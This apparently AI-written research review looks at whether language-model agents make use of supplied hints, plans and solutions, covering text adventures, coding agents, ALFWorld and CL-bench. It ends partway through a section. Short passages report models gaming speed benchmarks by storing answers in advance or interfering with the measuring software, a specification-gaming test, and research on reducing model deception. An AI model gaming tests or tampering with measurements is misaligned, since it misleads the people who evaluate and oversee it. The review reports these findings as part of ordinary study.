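### Newer coding models

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and coding ability has risen sharply since. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a software-repair test, which is close to the highest score possible given the test's errors. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. A model that can do this would probably have less trouble with training scripts than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

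A high SWE-Bench score doesn't guarantee success on these tests, however. Shetty and colleagues found in 2025 that agents that repaired faults well were still very poor at making software faster. Scores on speed tests have also become harder to interpret. The GSO leaderboard now has a separate column that penalises cheating, because the top models sometimes store answers in advance or interfere with the software that measures them. Similarly, a test of three newer models on speeding up the training of a small image classifier is titled *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. "Sota" is short for "state of the art", and "specification gaming" means meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose.

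As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the hint conditions of these studies with the newest models. In the closest recent case, Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 the paper on a training method, and the model's result still fell short of the original. This setup resembles the speedrun's paper hints, but the agent had to reproduce a full research result, so the case doesn't show how much Fable 5 would gain from pseudocode for a single change.

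A stronger model may also gain little from a supplied idea because its own ideas are just as good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods that make another model less prone to faults such as deception. Starting the agents from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. But the 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse than the agents' best ones, so the lack of improvement isn't evidence that the agents couldn't implement the ideas.

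## Do agents keep to a plan or a hint book through a long task?

A model uses an expert's explanation of a contest problem to write a single program. An agent may have to follow its guidance through hundreds of actions, and it sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. If $s$ is the guidance, $o_t$ is what the model observes at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes, the model draws that action from

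$$p_\theta(a_t \mid s, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t).$$

The guidance stays in the context while the record of observations and actions grows. Only a small part of the guidance matters at each turn, and the model has to recognise which part. A hint about a locked gate is useless until the agent reaches the gate, and by then the hint may be tens of thousands of tokens back. Small errors can also accumulate, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

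### Adventure games with the official hint booklets

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic Infocom text adventures. The program describes a place in words, and the player types short commands such as "open mailbox". A game can take a person more than 30 hours. Infocom also published hint booklets called InvisiClues, which give increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. Each model played each game once with the complete booklet in its context and once without.

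The booklets give hints rather than full walkthroughs. In *Zork I*, for example, the player comes to a dam with a control panel. According to the hints, the player can turn a bolt with the wrench after activating the panel with buttons in the Maintenance Room. The player still has to find the room and the wrench, work out which button to press, and return to the dam. In *Wishbringer*, the booklet recommends keeping an umbrella because the player can't wish for rain without one. A model has to act on that hint when it finds the umbrella, well before the umbrella is useful.

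The researchers marked checkpoints on the way to the end of each game and measured the highest percentage that a model reached. Each run lasted up to 500 turns, and the model could return to any earlier position. The table gives the results for nine of the 22 models. The share recovered is based on the assumption that a player who used the booklet perfectly would finish every game.

| Model | Progress without booklet | Progress with booklet | Share recovered | Games finished with booklet |
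| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 52% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 52% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 44% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 49% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 19% | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 13% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 31% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 10% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1% | 0 |

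All 22 models got further with the hint book, and the strongest models roughly doubled their progress. No model finished any game without it, but GPT-5 finished five of the 25 games with it and must have got a little over 60% of the way through the other 20 on average.

A model's score without the booklet was a poor predictor of how much the booklet would help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini each made about 23% progress alone, but with the booklet Gemini reached 61%, while the other two reached 38% and 32%. Using the booklet seems to take some ability that unaided play hardly measures, perhaps because every model gets stuck on the same early puzzles without hints. Each model played each game only once per condition, so small differences between models could be luck, but a gap of more than 20 points over 25 games is unlikely to be.

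The turn limit explains little of the remaining shortfall. When Phan and colleagues let five models play for 800 turns, GPT-5's progress with the hint book rose from 70.0% to 74.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose only from 57.2% to 58.6%.

Many of the failures came from models losing track of earlier events in a context that could exceed 100,000 tokens. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most couldn't get back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. The researchers' Hugging Face post, *TextQuests* (2025), adds that every leading model struggled with the *Zork I* maze. A hint booklet can't prevent a mistake like the one with the matchbook, because it doesn't record where a player has left things.

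It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from such lapses and how much from misreading the hints. A third condition, in which models get a complete walkthrough, would help separate the two causes. A model that fails even with the walkthrough's exact commands has probably lost track of where it is in the task, while one that succeeds with them but fails with the booklet has trouble interpreting hints.

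### Newer models on long games

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the newest models' performance with and without the hint booklets. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes how the Center for AI Safety, which developed TextQuests, also uses the games to measure how readily newer models take harmful actions, but those measurements don't show whether the booklets help.

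Some evidence suggests that newer models play text adventure games better. In the blog post *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the game's creator reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the dungeon. In two of three trials, Claude Fable 5 had worked out how a rotating room functions, but it had not finished the game. Both played inside software that made the model state and update hypotheses at every step and keep a map of causes and effects. The creator had adjusted that software the night before Opus 5's success, so the adjustment may explain part of the improvement.

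Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on *Earthborne Rangers*, a long card game. The newer models started from a higher level, but Epoch AI found no evidence that they were better than the older ones at learning during play. If the same is true of text adventures, a hint booklet may still help a strong model, because it supplies information the model would otherwise have to learn from its own mistakes.

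### A manual instead of hints

A long prompt doesn't necessarily help. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had versions of ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 play *Zork I* with two prompts. The short prompt named the game and explained how to reply. The detailed prompt drew on the game's manual. It listed the commands, warned about darkness and a thief, explained that treasures go in a trophy case, and gave general advice such as reading everything carefully.

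The detailed prompt made no visible difference. On average the models scored less than 10% of the 350 available points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75.

This doesn't conflict with the TextQuests results, because the detailed prompt contained practically no solutions to puzzles. The models in TextQuests received the games' original guidelines in both conditions, so the comparison measured the effect of the hints alone. A model that already knows how text adventures work gains little from a list of commands, just as a model that knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm gains little from reading it again. The scores aren't comparable either. Gerrits used the game's own points and ended a run when the player died, whereas a TextQuests player could go back and try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made over 10% more progress in TextQuests when they could go back.

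Gerrits ran each combination of model and prompt only five times, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The study reports 40 runs in total, but six model configurations with two prompts and five runs each would make 60. The chatbots could also draw on previous chats, so the runs may not have been independent.

In one run, for example, Claude remembered its instructions but applied them at the wrong time. It had left its treasures at the bottom of a chimney because it couldn't climb with them. At the top it headed for the trophy case, as the prompt instructed, but had nothing to put in it. It then went back for the treasures through a trap door, which locked behind it. Claude had already used that door once, so it should have known it would lock.

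### Measuring whether an agent follows a plan

Scores alone can't establish whether an agent followed its guidance. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, therefore compared the actions of software agents with the plan in their prompt. They analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix a reported fault in real software. The agents ran on software called SWE-agent, whose standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

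1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that triggers the fault.
3. Patch: change the code.
4. Validation: test the changed code.

This plan is a general procedure, not a solution to any particular fault. To score a run, Liu and colleagues assigned each action to a phase and calculated

$$\text{compliance} = \left( \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|} \cdot \frac{L}{|P|} \cdot \frac{|P|}{|P \cup A|} \right)^{1/3}.$$

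Here $P$ is the set of phases in the plan, $A$ is the set of phases that occur in the run, and $L$ is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order. The three fractions penalise missing phases, wrong order and extra phases.

Suppose an agent reads some code, patches it and submits the result. It has completed two of the four phases, in the right order, and added nothing else. Its compliance is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$, which seems high for an agent that did no testing. The formula also ignores quality, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

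Devstral-small, a coding model, went through nearly all the phases in order but also ran the software's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did little outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

### What happened when the plan changed

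Liu and colleagues then removed the plan or altered it. The table summarises the results on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Change to the prompt | What the agents did | Effect on problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | Devstral and GPT-5 mini kept to much of the usual workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly read code and patched it | Small drop for Devstral and GPT-5 mini, larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1 |
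| No reproduction phase | Devstral and GPT-5 mini reproduced the fault anyway | Drop for all four models |
| No validation phase | Some agents still tested their patches | Large drop for GPT-5 mini, slight for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added before and after | DeepSeek-V3 had trouble fitting the extra phases in | Small drop for Devstral and GPT-5 mini, larger for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Patch before reproduction | Devstral still reproduced the fault first | DeepSeek-V3 rose from 191 to 196; Devstral and GPT-5 mini fell moderately |
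| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others changed little | Rise for all four models |

Compliance was a poor measure of whether an agent used the plan. Devstral complied closely with the standard plan, but it followed much the same workflow and solved nearly as many problems without it. When the prompt asked for a different order, Devstral mostly kept to its usual one. Much of its compliance therefore came from habits learned in training. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, but removing the plan lowered its performance most, so the plan must have influenced its work in a way the measure doesn't capture.

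To test whether an agent uses a plan, an experimenter should compare its behaviour with and without the plan, or prescribe something the agent wouldn't normally do. An agent that doesn't follow the plan isn't always making a mistake, though. For example, reproducing a fault before trying to fix it is usually sensible, so an agent may be right to do it even when the plan leaves it out.

The link between compliance and success also varied by model. With the standard plan, successful runs had significantly higher compliance for Devstral and DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in its failed runs. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, it is probably because the model followed the plan more closely on harder problems. Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that compliance helps, because an agent that crashes early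 both misses phases of the plan and fails to fix the fault.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which failed for reasons that had little to do with planning. When the plan had no reproduction phase, R1 wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 runs, and the software eventually stopped it. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the researchers added a request for a summary at the end, a change that barely affected the other models. GPT-5 mini's large drop when the plan had no validation phase is better evidence. With no plan at all, that model often tests its patch without being told to, but a plan that ends with the patch may lead it to stop there.

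The standard plan could also make results worse. With the plan, each model failed on between 11 and 34 problems that it solved without one. Repeated runs, done to allow for chance, reduced this to between 4 and 16 per model. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent with the plan wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing its patch, unsuccessfully, to pass it. The agent without the plan skipped the test and fixed the fault. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model remembered some of these fixes from training, but the model may have done better just because it had no faulty test to mislead it.

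They repeated the experiments on 31 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, which are less likely to be in the training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents often gave up on reproducing the fault, and the DeepSeek models spent much of their effort alternating between reading code and patching it.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, but measured compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers think the reminders kept the agents from drifting into irrelevant work. A compliance measure based on phase labels would miss much of that benefit, because reading the wrong file counts as navigation just as reading the right one does.

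### Plans that the agent wrote itself

An agent might be expected to follow its own plan more faithfully than one given in the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow their own plans on household tasks in the text-based simulation ALFWorld, two sets of web-browsing tasks, and the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent first wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it acted one step at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

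Agents usually did not keep to their plans. Depending on the model, they kept to the plan in 22% to 27% of ALFWorld runs and 12% to 25% of SWE-bench runs. The rate was higher on the web tasks, up to 68% in one set. Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

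In one run, the agent planned to take a tomato, heat it in a microwave and put it in the bin. It heated the tomato, then spent eleven more actions opening, closing and using the microwave, checking what it was carrying and heating the tomato again. After 20 actions it still hadn't gone to the bin. But many departures from a plan are reasonable, because the agent writes the plan before it has seen the room. If it plans to take the tomato from the fridge and the fridge is empty, it has to look elsewhere.

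People can also disagree about whether an agent has kept to its plan, so the percentages above are rough. Two people independently judged 100 of the runs and agreed on 71%. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Having a plan in the context did little to improve success. The table compares this with having no plan and with "enforced" plans, where software rather than the model controls the order of work. Oota and colleagues tried four styles of enforced planning, and the last column for each test shows the best one.

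| Model | ALFWorld: no plan | ALFWorld: own plan in context | ALFWorld: best enforced plan | SWE-bench: no plan | SWE-bench: own plan in context | SWE-bench: best enforced plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 60.0% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

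Even with enforcement, agents' plan completion rates differed considerably from their task success rates. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 solved 84.0% of the tasks with a hierarchical plan, which divides the task into subgoals, but completed every step of the plan in only 37.1%, so it solved at least 46.9% of the tasks without finishing the plan. With a sequential plan, which the agent revises after each step, it always completed the plan but solved only 63.3% of the tasks.

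### Better plans or more attempts?

DeepSeek-V4's rise from 48.0% to 91.8% in ALFWorld overstates the benefit of enforcing a plan. Its best style, called search, writes several plans, carries out each one from a fresh start, and has a model choose the most promising result. On average it made more than three attempts per task, while the agent with a plan in its context made one. An agent that succeeds 48% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts with probability

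$$1 - 0.52^3 \approx 86\%,$$

although it would still have to recognise the successful attempt.

Oota and colleagues therefore ran the agent without a plan three times and chose a result by the same method. Search still did 12 to 38 percentage points better in ALFWorld, depending on the model, so extra attempts explain only part of its advantage.

Extra attempts explain much more of another apparent gain, the one from choosing the best style for each task. Gemma solved 60.0% of the ALFWorld tasks with the hierarchical style, and 78.1% with at least one of the three styles other than search. But it solved 81.3% at least once in three runs of the hierarchical style alone, so using different styles added nothing beyond the extra attempts.

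TextQuests avoids unequal attempts because the models had the same 500 turns and the same freedom to go back whether or not they had the booklet.

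## What decides whether a supplied solution is used?

An agent with the hint booklet in its context may still get stuck in a text adventure because the booklet leaves out a step, the relevant hint is too far back in the context, or the agent has fallen back on habits from training. The score is the same in each case, so to find the cause an experimenter has to change one thing and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

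### When half the evidence is worse than none

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, varied how complete the evidence was. They used ACPBench-Hard, which has eight types of questions about planning problems, with 130 questions of each type. In a reachability question, the model has to name a fact that can never become true, or answer that none exists. For example, if planes can land only at airports, no sequence of actions will put a plane at a warehouse across town.

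Answering reliably requires knowing everything that can become true. A planning program listed these facts, and the researchers put none, part or all of the list in the prompt, but never the answer itself. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.4% |
| Partial: facts that short plans can reach, about half of the full list | 36.9% |
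| Complete: all reachable facts | 70.0% |
| Complete, with the length of a plan that reaches each fact | 70.0% |

The partial list lowered the number of correct answers from 72 to 48, although everything on it was true. The model probably treated facts missing from the list as impossible, when they may only have needed a longer plan. If a van can reach ten towns and the list names the nearest five, a model asked for an unreachable town might well pick the sixth nearest, which the van can reach. If this explanation is right, stating clearly where the list stops should prevent many of these errors.

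Two controls show that the model relied on the content of the list. Irrelevant text of the same length left accuracy about where it was without evidence, while a list altered slightly to support a wrong answer lowered it by 22.8 percentage points. For Gemma-4-12B, a smaller model from another family, accuracy also fell with partial evidence (by 15.3 points) and rose with complete evidence (by 14.7 points).

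Assuming a perfect reader of the complete list would answer every question correctly, Qwen recovered about 33% of the available gain. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers capped the length of the lists and summarised the largest. Layout also affected accuracy. In a pilot on three types of question, accuracy was 52.2% with the evidence in plain bullet points and 43.3% with the same evidence in JSON, a data format used by programs.

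### Using a list that the model can't produce

Huang and colleagues also had Qwen write Python programs to list everything reachable, then ran them. Qwen answered 35.4% of the reachability questions correctly with these programs, compared with 56.9% when it reasoned without them and 70.0% when it was given the complete list. So the model could use an enumeration that it usually couldn't produce. In 68 of the 130 cases, they attribute the failure to a program that described or explored the problem wrongly. That category is a little vague, since it includes every failure other than a missing program, a crash, a timeout or a misread result.

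This is encouraging for supplied solutions, but it didn't extend to the two other types of question that need an overview of the whole problem. One asks for a landmark, a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. Accuracy there was 53.8% without the evidence and 52.3% with it. That isn't surprising, because the evidence was a complete list of what plans *can* reach, which doesn't identify what they *must* pass through.

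The other type asks for an action that can never become possible. Complete evidence raised the number of correct answers only from 9 to 13 out of 130. This small gain is harder to explain, because the prompt listed the possible actions and the model had to name one that wasn't on the list. A planning problem often has far more actions than facts, so the cap on the list's length may have mattered more here.

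The researchers offer a statistical reason why complete evidence may still leave many failures. They fitted several models of ability to the results of open language models on all eight types of question. The one they prefer gives language model $i$ two abilities, $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$, and gives question $j$ a difficulty on each, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$. The chance of a correct answer is

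$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as working out what a single action requires and changes, and the second as surveying what is reachable at all. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the model answers 48% of such questions correctly. A supplied list that raises the second to 1 can lift the score to 80% at most.

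Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. Complete evidence improved the second but hardly affected the first, which fits this account. However, the largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. The questions also test knowledge about planning problems rather than the ability to write plans. A partial plan might do less harm than a partial list, because a checker can show where the plan stops.

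### Failures when everything is in the prompt

Models score low on CL-bench even though each prompt contains everything needed to solve the task, so incomplete evidence can't explain their failures. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

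In one task, the context documents the software for a drone delivery fleet. The user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4, and asks for a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the documentation contains no such function. But its alternative plan left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone or the destination. It failed the task because it met only two of the four requirements.

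This strict scoring understates how well the models read. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and missing one of them fails the whole task. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76.0% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If the misses were independent, the model would have solved about $0.76^{16.6} \approx 1\%$ of the tasks, so the misses must be concentrated in some of them.

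Zhong and colleagues think the models mainly miss what they call specifications, rules about the form or procedure of the answer rather than its content. For example, a manual might require a particular warning in the log whenever a number is missing from a sequence. By their count, at least 55.4% of the requirements are specifications. Nothing in the user's question hints at 76.7% of these, but 95.5% can be traced to the task or its context.

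Specifications make up 75.3% of the misses in tasks that failed on a single requirement, which seems to be largely because the tasks contain so many of them. They don't seem to be harder than other requirements. The weighted average of the study's pass rates for eight kinds of specification is about 77%, practically the same as for all requirements.

To test their explanation, the researchers had the model find the specifications itself before answering. The method has four steps:

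1. The model reads the task and context and lists the rules that a valid answer must follow.
2. It drafts an answer with this list in its prompt.
3. It checks the draft against every item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever the check found.

This raised the share of tasks solved from 22.55% to 28.14% for GPT-5.1, from 16.14% to 22.31% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 14.14% to 19.42% for Qwen3.5-27B. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because general criticism of the draft used a similar amount and left the score at the baseline. Shuffled lists, which no longer matched their tasks, lowered the score below the baseline.

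The lists covered 94.4% of the specifications used in scoring, but the finished answers met only 81.1% of all requirements. GPT-5.1 evidently didn't always follow the rules it had written down. All of these models have had successors, so the scores are probably out of date.

Only some CL-bench tasks involve arranging actions in order, so the benchmark is indirect evidence about supplied plans. Still, the drone example suggests a likely failure in which a model uses the main steps of a supplied procedure but leaves out a condition that the user's request didn't mention.

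### Length and position

Every model that Dou and colleagues describe in their analysis of length solved fewer CL-bench tasks as the input grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate dropped by more than 20 points between inputs of up to 15,000 tokens and those of over 120,000. (Elsewhere the study gives 65,000 tokens as the longest input, so the two counts probably measure different things.)

Some of the decline with length may come from harder tasks. Tasks that require the model to discover a law from data or reason about a simulation have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 for tasks about specialist knowledge. They are also the hardest, with an average success rate of 11.8%.

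If length were the main problem, picking out the relevant passages first should help. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods on GPT-5.1, including several that retrieve or reorganise parts of the context and others that make the model review its work. None beat the plain prompt by more than one point. Two things weaken this evidence against length as the main problem. A retrieval system that searches for text related to the question can discard a rule that the question doesn't mention. The twelve scores are also all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks and therefore a standard error of about 2.4 points.

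Huang and colleagues' planning experiment offers a cleaner test. Irrelevant text made the prompt longer without changing the problem, and it barely affected accuracy. But this text was only as long as the list of evidence it replaced, so the result doesn't rule out harm from the much longer records that agents build up. In contexts of over 100,000 tokens, for example, models playing text adventures failed to recall where they had left things.

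We have less evidence about whether the plan's position in the prompt matters. Software agents that received their standard plan again every five steps solved more problems, possibly because the plan was closer to the next action. But repetition also emphasises the plan, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of position. An experimenter could isolate it by placing one copy of a plan at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt of fixed length.

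### Conflict with what the model learned in training

A supplied solution may also contradict what a model learned in training. The clearest case so far comes from a software task, in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying an old rule after experimenters had edited the task to contradict it. In another software task, Devstral mostly kept to its usual order of work when the prompt prescribed a different one. In planning, models score lower when names are meaningless, but this doesn't show that familiar meanings override a plan in the prompt.

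Dou and colleagues wrote some of the contexts in CL-bench by altering real facts or definitions, so what the models learned in training should sometimes mislead them. In their error analysis, at least 55% of each model's failed answers ignored something in the context and at least 60% misused something; one answer could do both. These categories don't distinguish a model that overlooked an altered rule from one that noticed the rule and preferred the original.

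In Huang and colleagues' study, by contrast, Qwen followed the misleading lists so readily that it got problems wrong that it could have solved by itself. However, Qwen had presumably never seen these planning problems, so the false lists conflicted with its reasoning, not with anything it had memorised. Models may follow the prompt about an unfamiliar delivery network but still fail to apply a changed rule in a very familiar puzzle.

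A direct test could use two Blocksworld prompts, one with the normal rules and one that lets the hand lift a block together with everything above it. Each prompt would include a plan that is valid under its own rules. If models used the normal plan well but kept "correcting" the other one, training would be the likely cause. Longer plans or extra text in only one prompt would spoil the comparison.

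### Information that is present inside the model but not used

A model may also take in information from the prompt and then fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this failure inside four open models, three from Gemma 3 and one from OLMo 2.

Each cell of a grid had an unrelated common word, for example 16 words for a four-by-four grid. The prompt contained only a random walk through the grid, written as the sequence of words on the cells visited, with each step going to a neighbouring cell. Other prompts used a line of cells and listed random pairs of neighbours.

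For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to predict what comes next. Lepori and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each word over its recent appearances and checked whether the averages had come to resemble the grid. One of their measures, the normalised Dirichlet energy, is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2},$$

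where $h_i$ is the average hidden state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they are not. A low value means that neighbours have similar hidden states. Take four words in a line, which form six pairs, three of them neighbours. If all six pairs are equally far apart inside the model, $E$ is 3/6, or 0.5. If the hidden states are themselves evenly spaced along a line, the squared distances are 1 for the three neighbouring pairs, 4 for two other pairs and 9 for the last, so $E$ is 3/20, or 0.15.

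The second measure is the correlation between distances inside the model and distances on the grid. The hidden states generally matched the grid better on both measures as the walk got longer.

The researchers then tested whether the models could use this structure. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it was at the start of their own answer, but often failed when the same kind of walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The hidden states during the walk matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

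A harder test added examples of a rule after the walk. Each example paired a word with, for instance, the word two cells below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best results on the four-by-four grid were around 40%. Scores were similar when the rule was one cell down, but a model could get 33% on that rule by naming a neighbour at random.

When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the small grid. They could therefore learn the rule from the examples, but had difficulty when they had to infer the grid from the walk. The hidden states of the words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the grid structure didn't carry over from the walk to the examples, where the models needed it.

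Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", but the models may never have had a usable representation. Neighbouring words on the grid are also next to each other in the text, so a model that mixes some information from the previous word into each hidden state would give neighbours similar hidden states without building anything like a map.

Stronger models had some of the same trouble. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which all reason before answering, did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were nearly perfect, so the ordinary meanings of the words didn't stop them from treating the words as places. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size.

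Example plans leave models to infer rules that a short explanation could state. CL-bench is not a planning benchmark, but it shows a similar difference, with success rates about six points lower when models had to work out a pattern from data than when the context stated the knowledge or rules. A supplied route may therefore be more useful with a map than with several other routes from which the model could in principle reconstruct the map.

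Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models to judge whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, and the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32.0% of cases, the classifier was right and the model was wrong. The researchers describe this as the model failing to express information contained in its hidden states.

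The 32.0% is weak evidence of that. If the classifier's successes were independent of the model's, the classifier would be right and the model wrong in $0.66 \times 0.50 = 33\%$ of cases. The classifier also learned from correct answers, so it may have picked up a signal that the model never uses. When the model had failed, supplied evidence corrected it no more often if the classifier was right (12.2%) than if the classifier was also wrong (14.3%). It therefore remains uncertain whether models fail at planning because they don't use information they have encoded.

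### Giving up on the procedure

Some models start with a suitable method and drop it when the problem gets large. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, studied this with formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Each prompt contained a complete grammar and one string, and the model had to decide whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes x, C becomes y and D becomes z. Starting from S, the only possible string is "y z x", so the grammar can't produce "z y x".

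The researchers generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models in 2025. Random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63.4%. On the largest grammars, every model scored at or below chance.

Standard methods for this problem take a number of steps proportional to

$$G \cdot \ell^3,$$

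where $G$ is the number of rules and $\ell$ is the length of the string. Going from 10 symbols to 50 therefore multiplies the work by 125. The models didn't write anything like that much more. Their answers grew longer at first, peaked at roughly 10% of the permitted length while the strings were still fairly short, and then became shorter.

Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models, and they used GPT-5 to classify it. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the length of the string or the number of ways to produce a symbol. One model rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The string was invalid anyway, so the answer counted as correct.

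OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must also have switched to guessing, because the length of their answers followed the same pattern. This is likely, given the low accuracy on long strings, but token counts alone can't prove it. The estimate of $G \cdot \ell^3$ steps is for a method that works on every string, and a model can sometimes reject an invalid string with a short, correct argument.

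The results also cannot show whether the models gave up or were unable to continue. A model that is likely to make a mistake somewhere in thousands of steps may do no worse by guessing. An experimenter could test this by requiring a written result for every step. If accuracy on long strings rose, the models had been stopping too early, but if the written steps were full of errors instead, the models could not carry out the procedure.

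*RELIC* gives models the rules but no procedure for applying them, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether models use a supplied algorithm. The Apple puzzles are closer to planning, but the models' shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles doesn't by itself show that they had stopped following the algorithm. Classifying their reasoning as *RELIC* does, with and without the algorithm in the prompt, would show whether supplying a procedure makes a model follow it for longer.

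## How should retrieval and tools be arranged so that a known solution gets used?

Software can help a model that abandons long procedures by looking up known solutions, doing calculations and testing results. Together, the model and software must find candidate solutions in a store, select one that fits, adapt it to the new instance, execute it and check the result.

Each job can go wrong. Suppose a company keeps its old delivery routes and needs one for today. A search that compares wording may find a route for the same goods in a different city. Among the routes for the right city, the system may select one that needs a larger van. The model may then add a new customer in a way that misses another customer's deadline, or miscopy an address while writing out the stops. A final check that only counts customers would miss both mistakes. If each of the five jobs succeeds 90% of the time, independently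 of the others, the system succeeds only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

Most experiments with supplied solutions don't test the first two jobs, because the experimenter has already done them by finding the right solution. A real retrieval system has to do them itself, so it will usually do worse.

### What to retrieve

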